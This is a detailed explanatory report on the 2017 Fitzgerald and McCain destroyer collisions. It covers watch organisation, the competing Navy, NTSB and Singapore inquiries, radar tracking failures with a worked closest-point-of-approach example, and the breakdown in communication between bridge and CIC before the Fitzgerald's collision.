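# Combat information center and bridge watch teams in the 2017 Fitzgerald and McCain collisions

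## The two watch teams, the two collisions and the inquiries

The USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain are United States Navy destroyers. In the summer of 2017, about nine weeks apart, each collided with a merchant ship in Asian waters in the dark. Seven sailors died on the Fitzgerald and ten on the McCain. The seas were nearly calm both times, and neither ship was in combat. Investigators therefore concentrated on what the watch teams knew about the ships around them and how well they could work their own equipment. Much of that equipment was automated, which also raises the question of whether people who supervise machines lose the skills that the machines take over.

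### The ship and its watch

The two ships are nearly identical destroyers of the Arleigh Burke class. In its collision reports, the U.S. Navy (2017) lists each as 505 feet long and about 9,000 tons, with a crew of roughly 300 and a home port of Yokosuka, Japan. They are called Aegis destroyers after the radar, computer and missile system they were built around. Aegis is mainly for air defense and does little to help a destroyer avoid other ships. On the night of the Fitzgerald's collision, the ship was too close to land to transmit with its main Aegis radar. To detect nearby ships, the crew had ordinary surface-search radars, the radio broadcasts of other ships, and their own eyes.

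A destroyer's crew works in shifts called watches. On the night of its collision, the Fitzgerald's team had the watch from 2200 to 0200. Watchstanders drive the ship from the bridge, which has windows. In the combat information center (CIC), which has no windows, the crew combines radar, communications and weapons information.

On the bridge, the officer of the deck (OOD) is responsible for the ship's safe navigation, assisted by a junior officer of the deck. The OOD decides on a course or speed but does not normally touch the controls. The conning officer turns the decision into spoken orders for rudder and engines. The helmsman steers and the lee helmsman sets the speed, though one person can do both jobs, as one did on the McCain on the morning of its collision. A senior enlisted sailor, the boatswain's mate of the watch, supervises them. When the McCain's captain wanted to slow down,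 for example, he told the OOD, the OOD ordered ten knots, the conning officer gave the order, and the lee helmsman then moved a throttle. A separate station near the stern, called after steering, can take over the rudder in an emergency.

David Larter, a reporter who once worked in a combat information center (CIC), describes its watch team in Defense News' *The Drift* (2019). Junior operations specialists (OS), the enlisted sailors who run the radars, make sure every nearby ship has a good track in the combat system. A surface watch supervisor directs them and reports to the surface warfare coordinator (SUWC), the senior person dealing with surface ships. A watch officer and a watch supervisor oversee the whole room. The tactical action officer (TAO) is in charge of everyone there and is the only person aboard who may fire weapons in the ship's defense without the captain's permission.

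The combat information center (CIC) is supposed to advise the bridge on avoiding other ships. It works out where each nearby ship is heading and its closest point of approach (CPA), which is how close it will come if neither ship changes course or speed. If a ship looks dangerous, the CIC reports it to the bridge and recommends a course and speed to avoid it. The bridge team makes the same calculations independently, and the two teams compare results. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) calls CIC watchstanders "primary advisors to the OOD" (officer of the deck) on safe navigation.

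This arrangement is awkward because the TAO may well be senior to the officer she advises. On the Fitzgerald the TAO was a lieutenant and the OOD a lieutenant junior grade, one rank below, yet the OOD was in charge of where the ship went. The Navy's investigator described the TAO as the OOD's adviser, supervisor and mentor. The OOD also had to keep the captain informed. The Fitzgerald's captain had left written orders to call him about any ship with a CPA of 6,000 yards (three nautical miles) or less, and whenever the OOD was in doubt.

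### Rules for meeting other ships

Under the international rules of the road, when two powered ships are crossing and might collide, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must give way. It should act early and, if it can, avoid passing ahead of the other. The other ship normally holds its course and speed so that its movements stay predictable, but it must act if the give-way ship does nothing. A ship in doubt about another's intentions must sound at least five short blasts on its whistle. The give-way ship bears most of the burden, but because both ships have duties, an inquiry can fault both for the same collision. A separate rule requires an overtaking ship to keep clear of the one it is passing.

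Local authorities set up traffic separation schemes near busy ports to separate ships heading in opposite directions, like the lanes of a divided road. The schemes also help a watch team anticipate where ships will come from. The Fitzgerald's approved route did not follow or account for the schemes in the area, and the U.S. Navy's collision report found that key supervisors did not know the schemes existed.

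The third aid is the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. It helps only if one ship transmits and the other checks it. All three merchant ships converging on the Fitzgerald were transmitting, but the destroyer's supervisors did not use AIS. Off Singapore, the McCain was not transmitting, and the tanker's master noticed that it did not appear on his AIS. The Comprehensive Review's remedies included a policy of having warships transmit on AIS and use it in heavy traffic.

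### The two collisions

The Fitzgerald left Yokosuka on 16 June 2017, bound for the Philippines. After a long day of training and loading, the captain went below at about 2300 and the ship headed out to sea through increasingly heavy traffic. *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, outlines what happened next. At about 0130 on 17 June, off Honshu, Japan, the destroyer was heading south at about 22 knots with 315 people aboard. The ACX Crystal was heading east-northeast for Tokyo at 18.5 knots. It was on the Fitzgerald's starboard side, so the Fitzgerald had to give way. Neither ship radioed the other, and neither took avoiding action until it was too late. The Crystal's bow crushed the captain's cabin and, below the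 waterline, opened a hole of about 13 by 17 feet beside a compartment where 35 sailors were off watch. Twenty-eight escaped the flooding and seven died.

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the McCain was in the westbound lane of the Singapore Strait, heading for a port visit and overtaking a slower Liberian-flagged tanker, the Alnic MC. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision* lists 14 watchstanders on the bridge, including the captain, who had been there since 0115. He ordered the crew to divide steering and speed control between two stations. While carrying out the order, a watchstander mistakenly moved steering along with speed control, and the helmsman reported that he had lost steering, although it was available the whole time. The destroyer swung to port across the tanker's path, and they collided at 0524. Ten sailors died in a compartment below the waterline and 48 were injured.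 The destroyer sustained over $100 million in damage and the tanker about $225,000, according to NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

### Who investigated, and why

At least six inquiries or sets of reports cover these events. They had different purposes, and some of the people who wrote them had a stake in the conclusions, so it matters which one a statement comes from.

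The Navy ran three investigations of its own into each collision. The command and admiralty investigations were legally privileged, so the Navy could withhold them to protect the government's position in future lawsuits. The third served only to establish that the sailors had died in the line of duty, so that their families could receive compensation. Admiral John Richardson, the Chief of Naval Operations, authorized separate reports on the two collisions, dated 23 October 2017, to inform the families, Congress and the public without releasing the privileged investigations themselves.

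These public reports describe the timeline and the flooding in detail and criticize the crews bluntly. Their main gap is their limited coverage of the merchant ships' mistakes. Fault between vessels was still an open legal question, and the Navy wrote that it was "not concerned about the mistakes made by" either merchant ship. The reports do mention, however, that the Crystal also did nothing until it was too late, and that a warning signal from the Alnic might have prevented the second collision. The Navy also had to correct the reports. According to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017), the first version of the McCain diagrams put the Alnic in the wrong traffic lane, and the Fitzgerald diagrams showed inaccurate headings.

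The most important of the withheld documents is the Fort report. Six days after the Fitzgerald's collision, the U.S. Navy named Rear Admiral Brian Fort, who had commanded a destroyer, to gather the evidence (*Navy Identifies Lead for USS Fitzgerald JAGMAN Investigation*, 2017). He submitted his report 41 days after the collision, more than three weeks before the McCain's. It became public only because Navy Times obtained a copy (*Worse than you thought*, 2019). According to the paper, the Navy withheld the "dual-purpose" investigation partly because it was also meant to prepare the Navy for lawsuits.

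Fort listed four causes: poor seamanship by the OOD, a joint failure of the bridge and CIC teams to use the people and instruments they had, the captain's surrender of his responsibility for the passage out to sea, and poor seamanship by the Crystal's second officer. Fort's internal inquiry for the Navy therefore assigned fault to the merchant ship, which the Navy's public inquiry declined to do.

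Richardson said there was "tremendous overlap" between the public report and the internal Fort report. Navy Times' *CNO defends hiding scathing internal report on Fitzgerald collision from public* (2019) disagreed, citing specifics about a punishing schedule, officers who distrusted one another, broken radars and sailors who could not work them. Both have a point. The public report does state, in about a sentence each, that watchstanders lacked basic radar knowledge and that they had come to accept faulty radar equipment as routine. It also states that the bridge and the CIC did not share information, but it does not suggest that personal distrust was one reason, which is a serious omission for anyone trying to understand a watch team. The Fort report is also limited as a source, because outsiders know it through what journalists chose to print.

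The Navy's second-ranking officer ordered the broader Comprehensive Review in August 2017 and assigned it to Fleet Forces Command, under Admiral Phil Davidson. A team of 34 military and civilian members completed it in 60 days. They examined the two fatal collisions and two lesser accidents from the same year, the grounding of the cruiser Antietam in January and the collision of the cruiser Lake Champlain with a fishing boat in May. They also read the investigations of other major accidents over the past decade. They called a factor causal if correcting it would have prevented the accident, and contributing if correcting it might have. They found that the bridge and CIC teams had failed to work together in all four cases.

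The Navy was still examining itself, and Larter writes in Defense News that the command in charge had escaped much scrutiny over the fleet's readiness. Davidson later gave critics grounds for complaint when, pressed at a Senate hearing in 2019, he pointed out that "280-odd other ships weren't having collisions." That is true, but it is weak evidence that the fleet was sound. His own team had warned against this inference, because ships in the western Pacific had kept completing their missions and those good outcomes had persuaded headquarters that the shortcuts were safe.

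Secretary of the Navy Richard Spencer commissioned a separate Strategic Readiness Review in September 2017. Defense News' *New SECNAV report criticizes Navy culture and top brass decisions* (2017) reports that Michael Bayer, chairman of the Defense Business Board, and Gary Roughead, a retired Chief of Naval Operations, led the team, which had no serving admirals. The team spent 90 days reviewing 30 years of budgets, command structure and careers, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Strategic Readiness Review* (2017). Its main conclusion, according to the U.S. Navy's testimony to Congress (2018), was that leaders had gradually accepted more risk and relaxed safety standards to meet operational and budget demands.

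The review drew two fair objections. Clark (2017), in *Reviewing the Navy’s Strategic Readiness Review*, praised its treatment of excessive deployments but found that it offered too little hard data. The National Interest's *Who Watches the Watchers in the U.S. Navy?* called it only "quasi-independent" because Roughead had led the Navy during part of the period it examined. The review is also of limited use here because its team deliberately looked beyond individual ships and crews. It can help explain why a watch team was badly prepared, but not what that team did.

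Singapore's inquiry was the earlier of two from outside the Navy. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018) states that its only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. It traces the collision to the McCain's sudden turn to port after missteps in transferring the propulsion controls. Because its investigators had the Alnic's recorded data and its crew's accounts, it also covers much of what the Navy set aside. The tanker was on autopilot, with three people on its bridge instead of the five that company rules required in the strait. Its master assumed that the destroyer would pass safely ahead. He sounded no signal, and the engine control was not moved to "stop" until 40 seconds after the impact. The bureau judged the tanker's actions insufficient, but noted that the whole sequence of events took less than three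 minutes.

The other outside body was the NTSB, which reported on both collisions. Its position on lawsuits is nearly the reverse of the Navy's, because federal law bars the use of Board reports as evidence in suits for damages, as the standard notice in NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess, Atlantic Ocean Off Port Canaveral, Florida* (2008) explains. The Board could therefore discuss both ships' mistakes without giving either side evidence to use in court. However, the Navy designated parts of the McCain report as controlled information, and those parts are blacked out, according to NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019).

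### Two verdicts from the same Board

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Fitzgerald collision was the bridge team's failure to take early and substantial action as the give-way ship. The contributing factors were poor communication and cooperation between the bridge and the CIC, the captain's insufficient planning, and the Navy's ineffective oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue. The Crystal's watch officer also contributed by detecting the destroyer late and doing too little once in doubt about it.

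The order is reversed for the McCain. The probable cause is the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The bridge team's loss of awareness is a contributing factor, as is its failure to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, which included telling nearby ships. Another is the steering system's backup manual mode, which let one station take control from another unintentionally. The statement does not mention the Alnic.

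The most likely reason for the difference is that the Fitzgerald's officers had a clear rule telling them to give way and a ship that could do it, while the McCain's crew faced a control system that hardly anyone aboard had properly learned. But the Navy also found that the Fitzgerald's officers had an unsatisfactory knowledge of the rules of the road, which is also a training failure, so someone could reasonably treat Navy oversight as the main cause in both cases. Larter disagrees about the Fitzgerald. He accepts that senior commanders failed the ship, but finds it hard to believe that they caused a SUWC to go a whole watch without making a single report to the bridge.

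The Fitzgerald statement also mentions the CIC, while the McCain statement does not. The Comprehensive Review, however, lists failures in basic watchstanding in the McCain's CIC among the contributing factors. In its first public verdict on the McCain, released in November 2017, the U.S. Navy placed much more of the blame on the ship than the NTSB would two years later. The Navy blamed "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance", but acknowledged that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to use the control console when steering failed.

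## Tracking nearby ships by radar, and how it failed on the Fitzgerald

The U.S. Naval Institute's *We were warned … yet here it is for all to see* cites ProPublica, a news organization, as reporting that the surface watch supervisor's radar screen in the combat information center (CIC) showed five ships just before the Fitzgerald's collision, none of them close. Another member of the surface team, who worked a camera, told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that he had seen at least 80 ships, according to Defense News' *Fitzgerald revisited* (2020). He may have been counting over several hours, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Even so, the radar team was missing most of the traffic, including the container ship that was about to hit the Fitzgerald.

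Turning a radar echo into a warning takes several steps. Operators tune the radar so that ships stand out from the waves. They acquire each ship (a "contact") as a track, a running record of its position, course and speed. They keep the track current and use it to calculate the closest point of approach (CPA). Then they check the result against the Automatic Identification System (AIS) and what the lookouts see, and report any ship that will come too close. A mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones, and on the Fitzgerald something went wrong at every step.

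Most of the account below comes from the Fort report and from Fort's testimony at a 2018 hearing for CIC officers. ProPublica worked from the same confidential reports that Navy Times published in part, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The hearing is a better check on Fort's account because defense witnesses could contradict him, and did so on one important point.

### Tuning the radar

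A radar sends out a pulse of radio energy and times the echo. A long pulse carries more energy and finds ships farther away, but it blurs nearby ones. The Fitzgerald's SPS-67 surface-search radar has three pulse lengths: 1.0, 0.25 and 0.10 microseconds. Radio waves travel about 328 yards in a microsecond. Because the signal has to go out and back, the long pulse smears each echo over half that distance, about 164 yards, and the short pulse over about 16. At any given distance, the long pulse also covers ten times as much sea surface as the short one, so more of the returning signal is clutter (unwanted echoes from waves) and ships are harder to pick out.

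Near a coast in heavy traffic, the short pulse is the right choice, and its limited range matters little. FAS, a research group that publishes reference pages on naval equipment, lists the radar's short-pulse rate as 2,400 pulses a second. At that rate, an echo from a target up to about 34 nautical miles away can return before the next pulse goes out. That is as far as any watch team needs to see to avoid a collision in the next half hour.

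The National Imagery and Mapping Agency's *Radar Navigation and Maneuvering Board Manual* (2001) describes other adjustments the operator has to make. Gain amplifies everything, so too much fills the screen with speckle and too little loses weak echoes. Another control reduces the gain at close range, where echoes from waves are strongest, but reducing it too much removes small nearby vessels from the screen. The rain control suppresses the broad smear of a shower, but it can also weaken the echoes of ships.

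On the night of the collision, the SPS-67 radar was in long pulse. Defense News reports that Fort's investigators found that the pulse switch on the CIC console did not work and that the pulse was set from a radar control room elsewhere in the ship. They thought the radar had probably not been in short pulse all year. Navy Times' *The ghost in the Fitz's machine* describes a broken radar control button covered with masking tape. Someone had opened a work order for new buttons in early December 2016, 194 days before the collision, while the ship was in dry dock. The Navy's records listed the radar as operational, but Fort judged it degraded. His team found no casualty report, the formal notice that equipment has failed.

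Several sailors also understood only roughly how to tune a radar. One told Fort that he routinely saw sets so badly adjusted that visible ships did not appear on them. Another had watched colleagues ask a supervisor for help with tuning and be told "do it how you like it." Some used the rain control when there was no rain.

Defense witnesses at the hearing argued that the CIC team could not be blamed for the pulse length, because engineers controlled the setting in a separate room and people in the CIC would not have known it was wrong, according to Stars and Stripes' *Fitzgerald collision hearing brings ship's ongoing radar problems into focus*. They may well be right about the setting, but their argument is weaker on the clutter, which the operators could see for the whole watch. The surface warfare coordinator (SUWC) told the NTSB that targets kept popping up on his screen and that his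 supervisor's screen had a lot of clutter. He did not ask for the technician on the watch bill to come and look.

How much a technician could have helped is less certain. ProPublica reported that the technician in charge of the ship's radar was on medical leave with no replacement, and Navy Times wrote that nobody was available to fix the set. But changing the pulse length doesn't require a repair. Larter, of Defense News, thinks a half-competent electronics technician would have spotted the problem at once.

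### Acquiring and following a contact

The SPS-67 radar can follow a ship automatically once an operator has selected it. Otherwise, the operator has to mark the ship's echo repeatedly by pressing a button, and the system calculates course and speed from the marks.

The Fitzgerald's team tracked nearby ships by hand. Fort testified that a petty officer in the CIC pressed a button 1,000 times in an hour to follow four or five ships, when the radar could have tracked 50 automatically. That is one press every 3.6 seconds, or a new position for each of five ships every 18 seconds. Fort said this was "not really what I would call vigilant activity," and the pace supports his judgment. Someone working that fast has little attention left for noticing new ships.

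The crew had switched automatic tracking off because they believed it caused trouble. Sailors told Fort that they "don't want to mess it up," and the SUWC and his supervisor worried that automatic tracking would crash the system. It is hard to determine whether there was a real fault. Lieutenant Commander Ritarsha Furqan, who left the ship before the collision, attributed some of the bugs to "a ghost in the machine" and testified that technicians in port could not reproduce them. Her account could fit either an intermittent fault that appears only at sea or operator error, which the ship's electronics technicians said was behind many of the complaints they received. One watchstander reported that the radar was not acquiring targets when he did not know how to acquire one.

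The radar could track at most fifty contacts, and the crew might not have got that many good tracks that night. Automatic trackers can mistake waves for ships, and a radar set to long pulse close to shore would have picked up many waves. The team would have had to fix the tuning first, but even a dozen reliable tracks would have been much better than five.

According to the U.S. Navy's public collision report, watchstanders tried to start a radar track on the ACX Crystal at 0110, when it was 11 nautical miles away, but failed. The report does not explain why they failed or name the team that tried.

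### Calculating the closest point of approach

To find the CPA, treat your own ship as a fixed point. Let **r** be the contact's position relative to you, and **v** its velocity relative to you, which is its velocity minus your own. If neither ship changes course or speed, the contact moves past you along a straight line. Its position after time t is **r** + **v**t, and setting the rate of change of its distance to zero gives the time to the closest point and the distance at that moment:

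t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

d = |**r** × **v**| / |**v**|

The relative position **r** = (x, y) and relative velocity **v** = (u, w) each list the east component first and the north component second. Their dot product **r** · **v** is xu + yw, and their cross product **r** × **v** is xw − yu. The relative speed |**v**| is √(u² + w²). A negative t means the ships have already passed their closest point.

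In an invented case roughly like the Fitzgerald's, a destroyer heads south at 20 knots, and a contact 6 nautical miles to its west and 7 to its south heads east at 18 knots. The contact's relative position is **r** = (−6, −7), and its relative velocity is **v** = (18, 0) − (0, −20) = (18, 20). The dot product is −248 and |**v**|² is 724, so the ships will be closest in 0.343 hours, or about 21 minutes. The cross product is 6 and the relative speed is 26.9 knots, so they will pass 0.22 nautical miles apart, or about 450 yards. That is a near miss for ships the size of the Fitzgerald and the Crystal, which are about 168 and 243 yards long.

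Here is what someone on the destroyer would observe:

| Minutes elapsed | Bearing of the contact | Range in nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220.6° | 9.2 |
| 5 | 220.2° | 7.0 |
| 10 | 219.3° | 4.7 |
| 15 | 216.9° | 2.5 |
| 20 | 180.0° | 0.3 |

Sailors learn that a contact is on a collision course if its bearing stays steady while its range falls. In this case the range halves in the first ten minutes while the bearing shifts by only about 1.3 degrees, which is hard to detect by eye. The bearing changes quickly only near the end, when a large ship has little time to get out of the way.

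The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. If the operator's track shows the contact at 17 knots instead of 18, the CPA falls from 450 yards to about 77, turning a near miss into a collision. The contact also passes behind the destroyer instead of ahead of it.

A one-knot error is easy to make. A ship moving at one knot covers about 100 yards in three minutes, so if an operator marks an echo twice in that time and misplaces one mark by 100 yards, the calculated speed can be off by a knot. At the contact's starting range, a bearing error of half a degree displaces it by about 160 yards, and the long pulse smears the echo by about as much in range. Taking more positions over a longer time reduces the speed error, because the same 100 yards spread over 12 minutes is only a quarter of a knot. Automatic tracking does this continually, and a patient operator can do it by hand.

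The pencil method does the same calculation as the formula on a maneuvering board, a printed sheet with the plotter's own ship at the center, rings for range and spokes for bearing. The plotter marks the contact's position at three or more times and draws a line through the marks. The shortest distance from the center to that line is the CPA. In the invented case, marks made three minutes apart are about 1.3 nautical miles from each other, which gives the relative speed and so the time remaining. The line misses the center by only a fortieth of the range at the first mark, so the plotter has to draw carefully. Adding the destroyer's own velocity as an arrow gives the contact's true course and speed.

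The captain's written orders required both the bridge and the CIC to work maneuvering boards for any contact with a closest point of approach of 10,000 yards or less. They also required the CIC to use a plotting table that traces the ship's own movement on a roll of paper. Neither team worked any maneuvering boards, according to Defense News, and the CIC did not use the table. The Navy's timeline has six entries between 2350 and 0108 in which ships passed within three nautical miles, one of them at about 650 yards. No one worked out the other ship's course and speed in any of the six.

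### Two calculations that went wrong

At 0117, the officer of the deck (OOD) used radar to plot a ship that she took to be the Crystal and calculated that it would pass 1,500 yards to starboard at its closest. The Navy could not establish whether she was tracking the Crystal or another merchant ship. Several were close together on similar courses, and the Navy concluded that she confused the Crystal with one that would pass farther off. Her calculation may have been correct for that other ship.

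The second case is a turn that nobody interviewed could explain. The Fitzgerald's deck log records an order at 0122 to change course from 190 degrees to 200, and data from another merchant ship, the Wan Hai 266, confirm that the destroyer had come around by 0124. An NTSB study calculated that if it had stayed on 190, it would have crossed ahead of the Crystal with a closest point of approach of about 1,000 yards. The Navy's public report does not mention the turn and has the ship on a constant course of 190 at 20 knots. The NTSB gives the speed as about 22 knots.

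Larter suspects that the turn was an attempt to avoid the Crystal and was exactly the wrong move. The invented case shows how that could happen if the contact's speed is reduced to 14 knots, so that the destroyer now crosses ahead of it, as the Fitzgerald was going to do. The figures compare what the destroyer could do at the start, treating each change as instant.

| Destroyer's action | CPA in yards | Which ship crosses ahead |
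|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | Destroyer |
| Turn 10° to starboard | 320 | Contact |
| Slow to 16 knots | 190 | Contact |
| Slow to 10 knots | 4,500 | Contact |
| Turn 50° to starboard | 8,100 | Contact |

A small change eliminates the destroyer's lead without letting the other ship get clear, while a large one puts the other ship well ahead. This is one reason to take "substantial" action, as the NTSB described it in its probable cause.

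At 0122, the junior officer of the deck recommended slowing, and the OOD replied that it would make things worse. Larter objects that she could not have known this, since nobody had done the calculation. He is right, but the table suggests that her worry had some basis. Slowing a little might have made things worse, while slowing a lot would probably have worked, and she would have needed a plot to know how much was enough.

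The NTSB called the unexplained turn a critical error, which is a fair explanation of why the ships collided. But 1,000 yards was already far inside the 6,000 yards at which the captain wanted to be called, and the Fitzgerald should not have been planning to cross ahead at all.

### Checking the radar against other sources

AIS labels each ship with its name, so it could have resolved the OOD's confusion. Fort learned at least part of the reason the supervisors did not use it. The AIS laptop in the CIC kept crashing, and technicians had warned people not to move it because jostling a cable could short it out. His team found the laptop tucked behind other consoles. Furqan testified that the equipment was on loan to the ship, which limited upgrades and maintenance, and that it sometimes locked up until someone restarted it.

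That is a good reason to distrust AIS, but watchstanders should still check it when it is running. Larter writes that the SUWC had an AIS display next to his console but did not seem to compare it with his radar screen. The AIS display was working at the end of the watch, because the Crystal appeared on it shortly before the collision, already dangerously close. Fort testified that neither the SUWC nor the tactical action officer (TAO) had complained about the cable.

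The Fitzgerald was not transmitting its own position, so merchant crews could not check their radar against AIS either. According to the U.S. Navy's Comprehensive Review, the warships in all three 2017 collisions kept AIS in receive-only mode.

A US Navy lookout manual (2005) requires lookouts to report everything in their assigned sector to both the OOD and the CIC watch officer. The Fitzgerald's lookouts watched only the port side, but the three converging merchant ships were to starboard. ProPublica attributed the lack of a starboard lookout partly to a shortage of people. The Comprehensive Review found that in each of the three collisions, at least one person with lookout duties failed to check whether an approaching ship was on a steady bearing, which requires only a sight mounted over a compass.

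Equipment problems excuse the camera operator least. He worked for the SUWC, his camera functioned, and he saw dozens of ships. The NTSB concluded that people in the CIC who saw contacts apparently did not tell the rest of the CIC team about them.

### Reporting in time

The Fitzgerald's captain required the officer of the deck (OOD) to call him about any ship expected to pass within 6,000 yards, early enough to leave room to maneuver. The call was due when the ship was 10,000 yards away or 20 minutes before its closest point of approach, whichever came first.

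For fast ships on crossing courses, the 20-minute limit comes first. In the invented case, it falls about half a minute after the start, when the contact is still 9 nautical miles away, so the team must already have been tracking it from farther out. On the Fitzgerald, 20 minutes before the collision was 0110, the same minute in which the watchstanders tried and failed to start a track on the Crystal. Poor tuning and a missed acquisition therefore used up the time in which the team was supposed to finish the calculation under the orders.

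Only one of the six close passes in the Navy's timeline led to a call to the captain. In that case, four ships passed to port at 0034 with a closest point of approach of 1,500 yards. According to the timeline, the watch did not have them on radar.

### Broken equipment and unused equipment

The ship's equipment had many faults, some of which the crew could not fix. One CIC radar console had been out of order for at least four months. The SPS-73, the other main navigation radar, sometimes showed the destroyer heading the wrong way or locked up altogether. A third radar, used for warfare, was slow to acquire targets, and a note on its repair record read "Declared hopeless." The electronic chart system, the Voyage Management System, froze for minutes at a time, and technicians had taken parts from the captain's set to keep it running. In April 2017, technicians were due to look at the chart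 system and the SPS-73 was due for a new antenna, but the Navy changed the ship's schedule and neither job took place.

People facing discipline had reason to stress these problems. When the OOD pleaded guilty, she said that the bridge's SPS-73 was malfunctioning and that her team was actively tracking more than 200 ships, according to SOFREP's *Officer on duty during Fitzgerald collision enters guilty plea*. Other reports support her account of the radar. Her figure of 200 ships is harder to believe, because in the Navy's timeline the watchstanders were tracking three at 0125, including the Crystal. Fort was writing partly to prepare the Navy for lawsuits, but that gave him little obvious reason to exaggerate the failings of its own sailors.

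It seems unlikely that a working pulse switch would have made much difference that night, though its failure is the strongest argument for blaming the equipment. An operator could have used it to clear up the screen in seconds. But Fort testified that most of the people he interviewed did not know the radar controller was out of order or what they were able to control, and anyone who had tried to change the pulse length from the CIC would have found out. The Comprehensive Review also found operators using the wrong range scale or the wrong tuning in all four of the 2017 accidents, and the other ships did not have the Fitzgerald's broken button.

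The Fitzgerald's crew had at least some reason to think automatic tracking was faulty, and the ship's technicians had failed to find the cause. The team instead tracked ships by hand, but without the paper plots that make hand tracking reliable. As a result, they could track fewer ships than the automatic system could, and they had no plots to check their tracking against.

Equipment faults largely explain why the CIC had a bad picture of nearby ships when the watch began at 2200, but not why the picture was just as bad three and a half hours later. By then the team could have called a technician, looked at AIS, asked the camera operator or plotted contacts by hand. They could also have looked at the Voyage Management System in the CIC, which Fort found was displaying the contacts the OOD was tracking on the SPS-73 on the bridge. Those contacts were closer and more numerous than the ones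 the surface team was tracking.

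## What the Fitzgerald's combat information center and bridge did not tell each other

The Fitzgerald's bridge team and its combat information center (CIC) team told each other nothing about the ships around them from the start of their watch at 2200 until the collision at 0130. Rear Admiral Brian Fort testified that there was "zero communication" between the two, Navy Times reported. The bridge team could see the approaching ships but had no reliable calculation of how close they would come. The CIC team had missed most of the ships, but it had the people and time to help because it thought the night was quiet.

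### The bridge from 2300 to 0130

The captain, Commander Bryce Benson, left the bridge at 2300. The executive officer, who is second in command, and the navigator followed about five minutes later. That left Lieutenant junior grade Sarah Coppock, the officer of the deck (OOD), in charge of the bridge. It was Benson's first passage from Yokosuka to the open sea as captain, and some of the bridge team had never made it or made it only in daylight, according to Navy Times.

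Fort found it "inexplicable" that neither senior officer stayed, but it was normal for this ship. Navy Times' *A warship doomed by 'confusion, indecision, and ultimately panic' on the bridge* reports that in 78 days at sea between February and May, the captain was on the bridge between 2200 and 0600 only four times. Most of those days were under Benson's predecessor, Commander Robert Shu, who told Navy Times that he stopped by the bridge every night before going to bed. Both statements can be true if he usually went to bed before 2200. Having the captain on the bridge doesn't guarantee safety, since the McCain's captain had been on his for four hours when it collided. But once Benson had gone below, he would learn about a dangerous ship only if someone called him.

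Between 2311 and 2345 the Fitzgerald kept to 16 knots because of the traffic, then sped up to 20, according to the timeline in the U.S. Navy's collision report. It did not slow down again, though the traffic grew heavier as it passed the island of Oshima. At 0054 the ship turned to course 190, almost due south, toward a stream of merchant ships coming east out of a traffic separation scheme. At 0108 it crossed another ship's bow at about 650 yards. At 0110 the ACX Crystal, one of three merchant ships approaching from starboard, was 11 nautical miles away.

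| Time | Distance to the Crystal (nautical miles) | On the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0117 | 7.3 | The OOD plots a ship she takes for the Crystal and expects it to pass at 1,500 yards |
| 0120 | 5.7 | The junior officer of the deck sights the Crystal and reports that it will cross the destroyer's track |
| 0122 | 4.6 | The junior officer of the deck recommends slowing, and the OOD declines |
| 0125 | 3.0 | The OOD notices the Crystal closing fast and considers turning right |
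| 0127 | 1.9 | She orders a right turn, cancels it, and orders full speed and a left turn |
| 0129 | 0.8 | The boatswain's mate of the watch takes the helm and carries out the second order |

Only the 0125 distance comes from the Navy. Together with the 11 miles at 0110, it implies the ships were closing at about 32 knots, or a little over 1,000 yards a minute. The other distances are calculated from this rate, assuming it was steady.

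The Navy put the destroyer's speed at 20 knots and the NTSB put it at 22.1, possibly because the Navy used the speed the OOD had ordered and the NTSB used the speed the ship actually made. Over the 20 minutes before the collision, that difference amounts to about 1,400 yards, nearly the distance at which the OOD expected to pass.

That 1,500 yards should have worried the OOD even if it had been correct. The U.S. Navy's Comprehensive Review states that she expected to cross ahead of a ship that she knew had the right of way, although the rules required her to avoid doing so if she could. The captain's orders also required her to call him at least 20 minutes before any pass that close. At 0117 the Crystal was less than 14 minutes away, so the call was already late. According to the Review, she began preparing a report to him but never delivered it. By 0125 her team had also calculated that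 one of the other merchant ships would pass at 2,000 yards and that another posed a risk of collision, but she still did not call him.

Her first order at 0127 was to turn right to course 240, which would have taken the destroyer behind the Crystal. According to the Review, she then judged that there was not enough room, but a rough calculation suggests that there was. If the destroyer had settled on 240 by 0128 and the Crystal had held its course, the Crystal would have crossed ahead by somewhat over 1,000 yards. Even if the turn had taken until 0129, the ships would have missed, though the distance would have been an uncomfortably close 700 yards or so.

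Instead she ordered full speed and a left turn, which meant trying to outrun the Crystal across its bow. The conning officer "froze", and soon both officers were shouting at the helmsman. In the Navy's timeline, the boatswain's mate took over at 0129, while the Comprehensive Review says the orders took effect only 30 seconds before impact. The ships were then between 500 and 1,700 yards apart. The Crystal began turning right at about the same moment.

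To choose between turning right and left in those minutes, the OOD needed a calculation she could not do in her head. The CIC's job was to do that calculation and recommend a course and speed.

### The CIC during the same hours

The CIC team learned that the Crystal was a danger about one minute before the impact. *USS Fitzgerald Combat Team Unaware of Approaching Merchant Ship Until Seconds Before Fatal Collision* (Sam LaGrone, USNI News, 2018) reports on the 9 May 2018 hearing for two of the officers on watch there, Lieutenant Natalie Combs, the tactical action officer (TAO), and Lieutenant Irian Woodley, the surface warfare coordinator (SUWC). When the Crystal appeared on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), Woodley had the camera operator point the gun camera toward it. The operator saw the bow fill his screen seconds before it hit.

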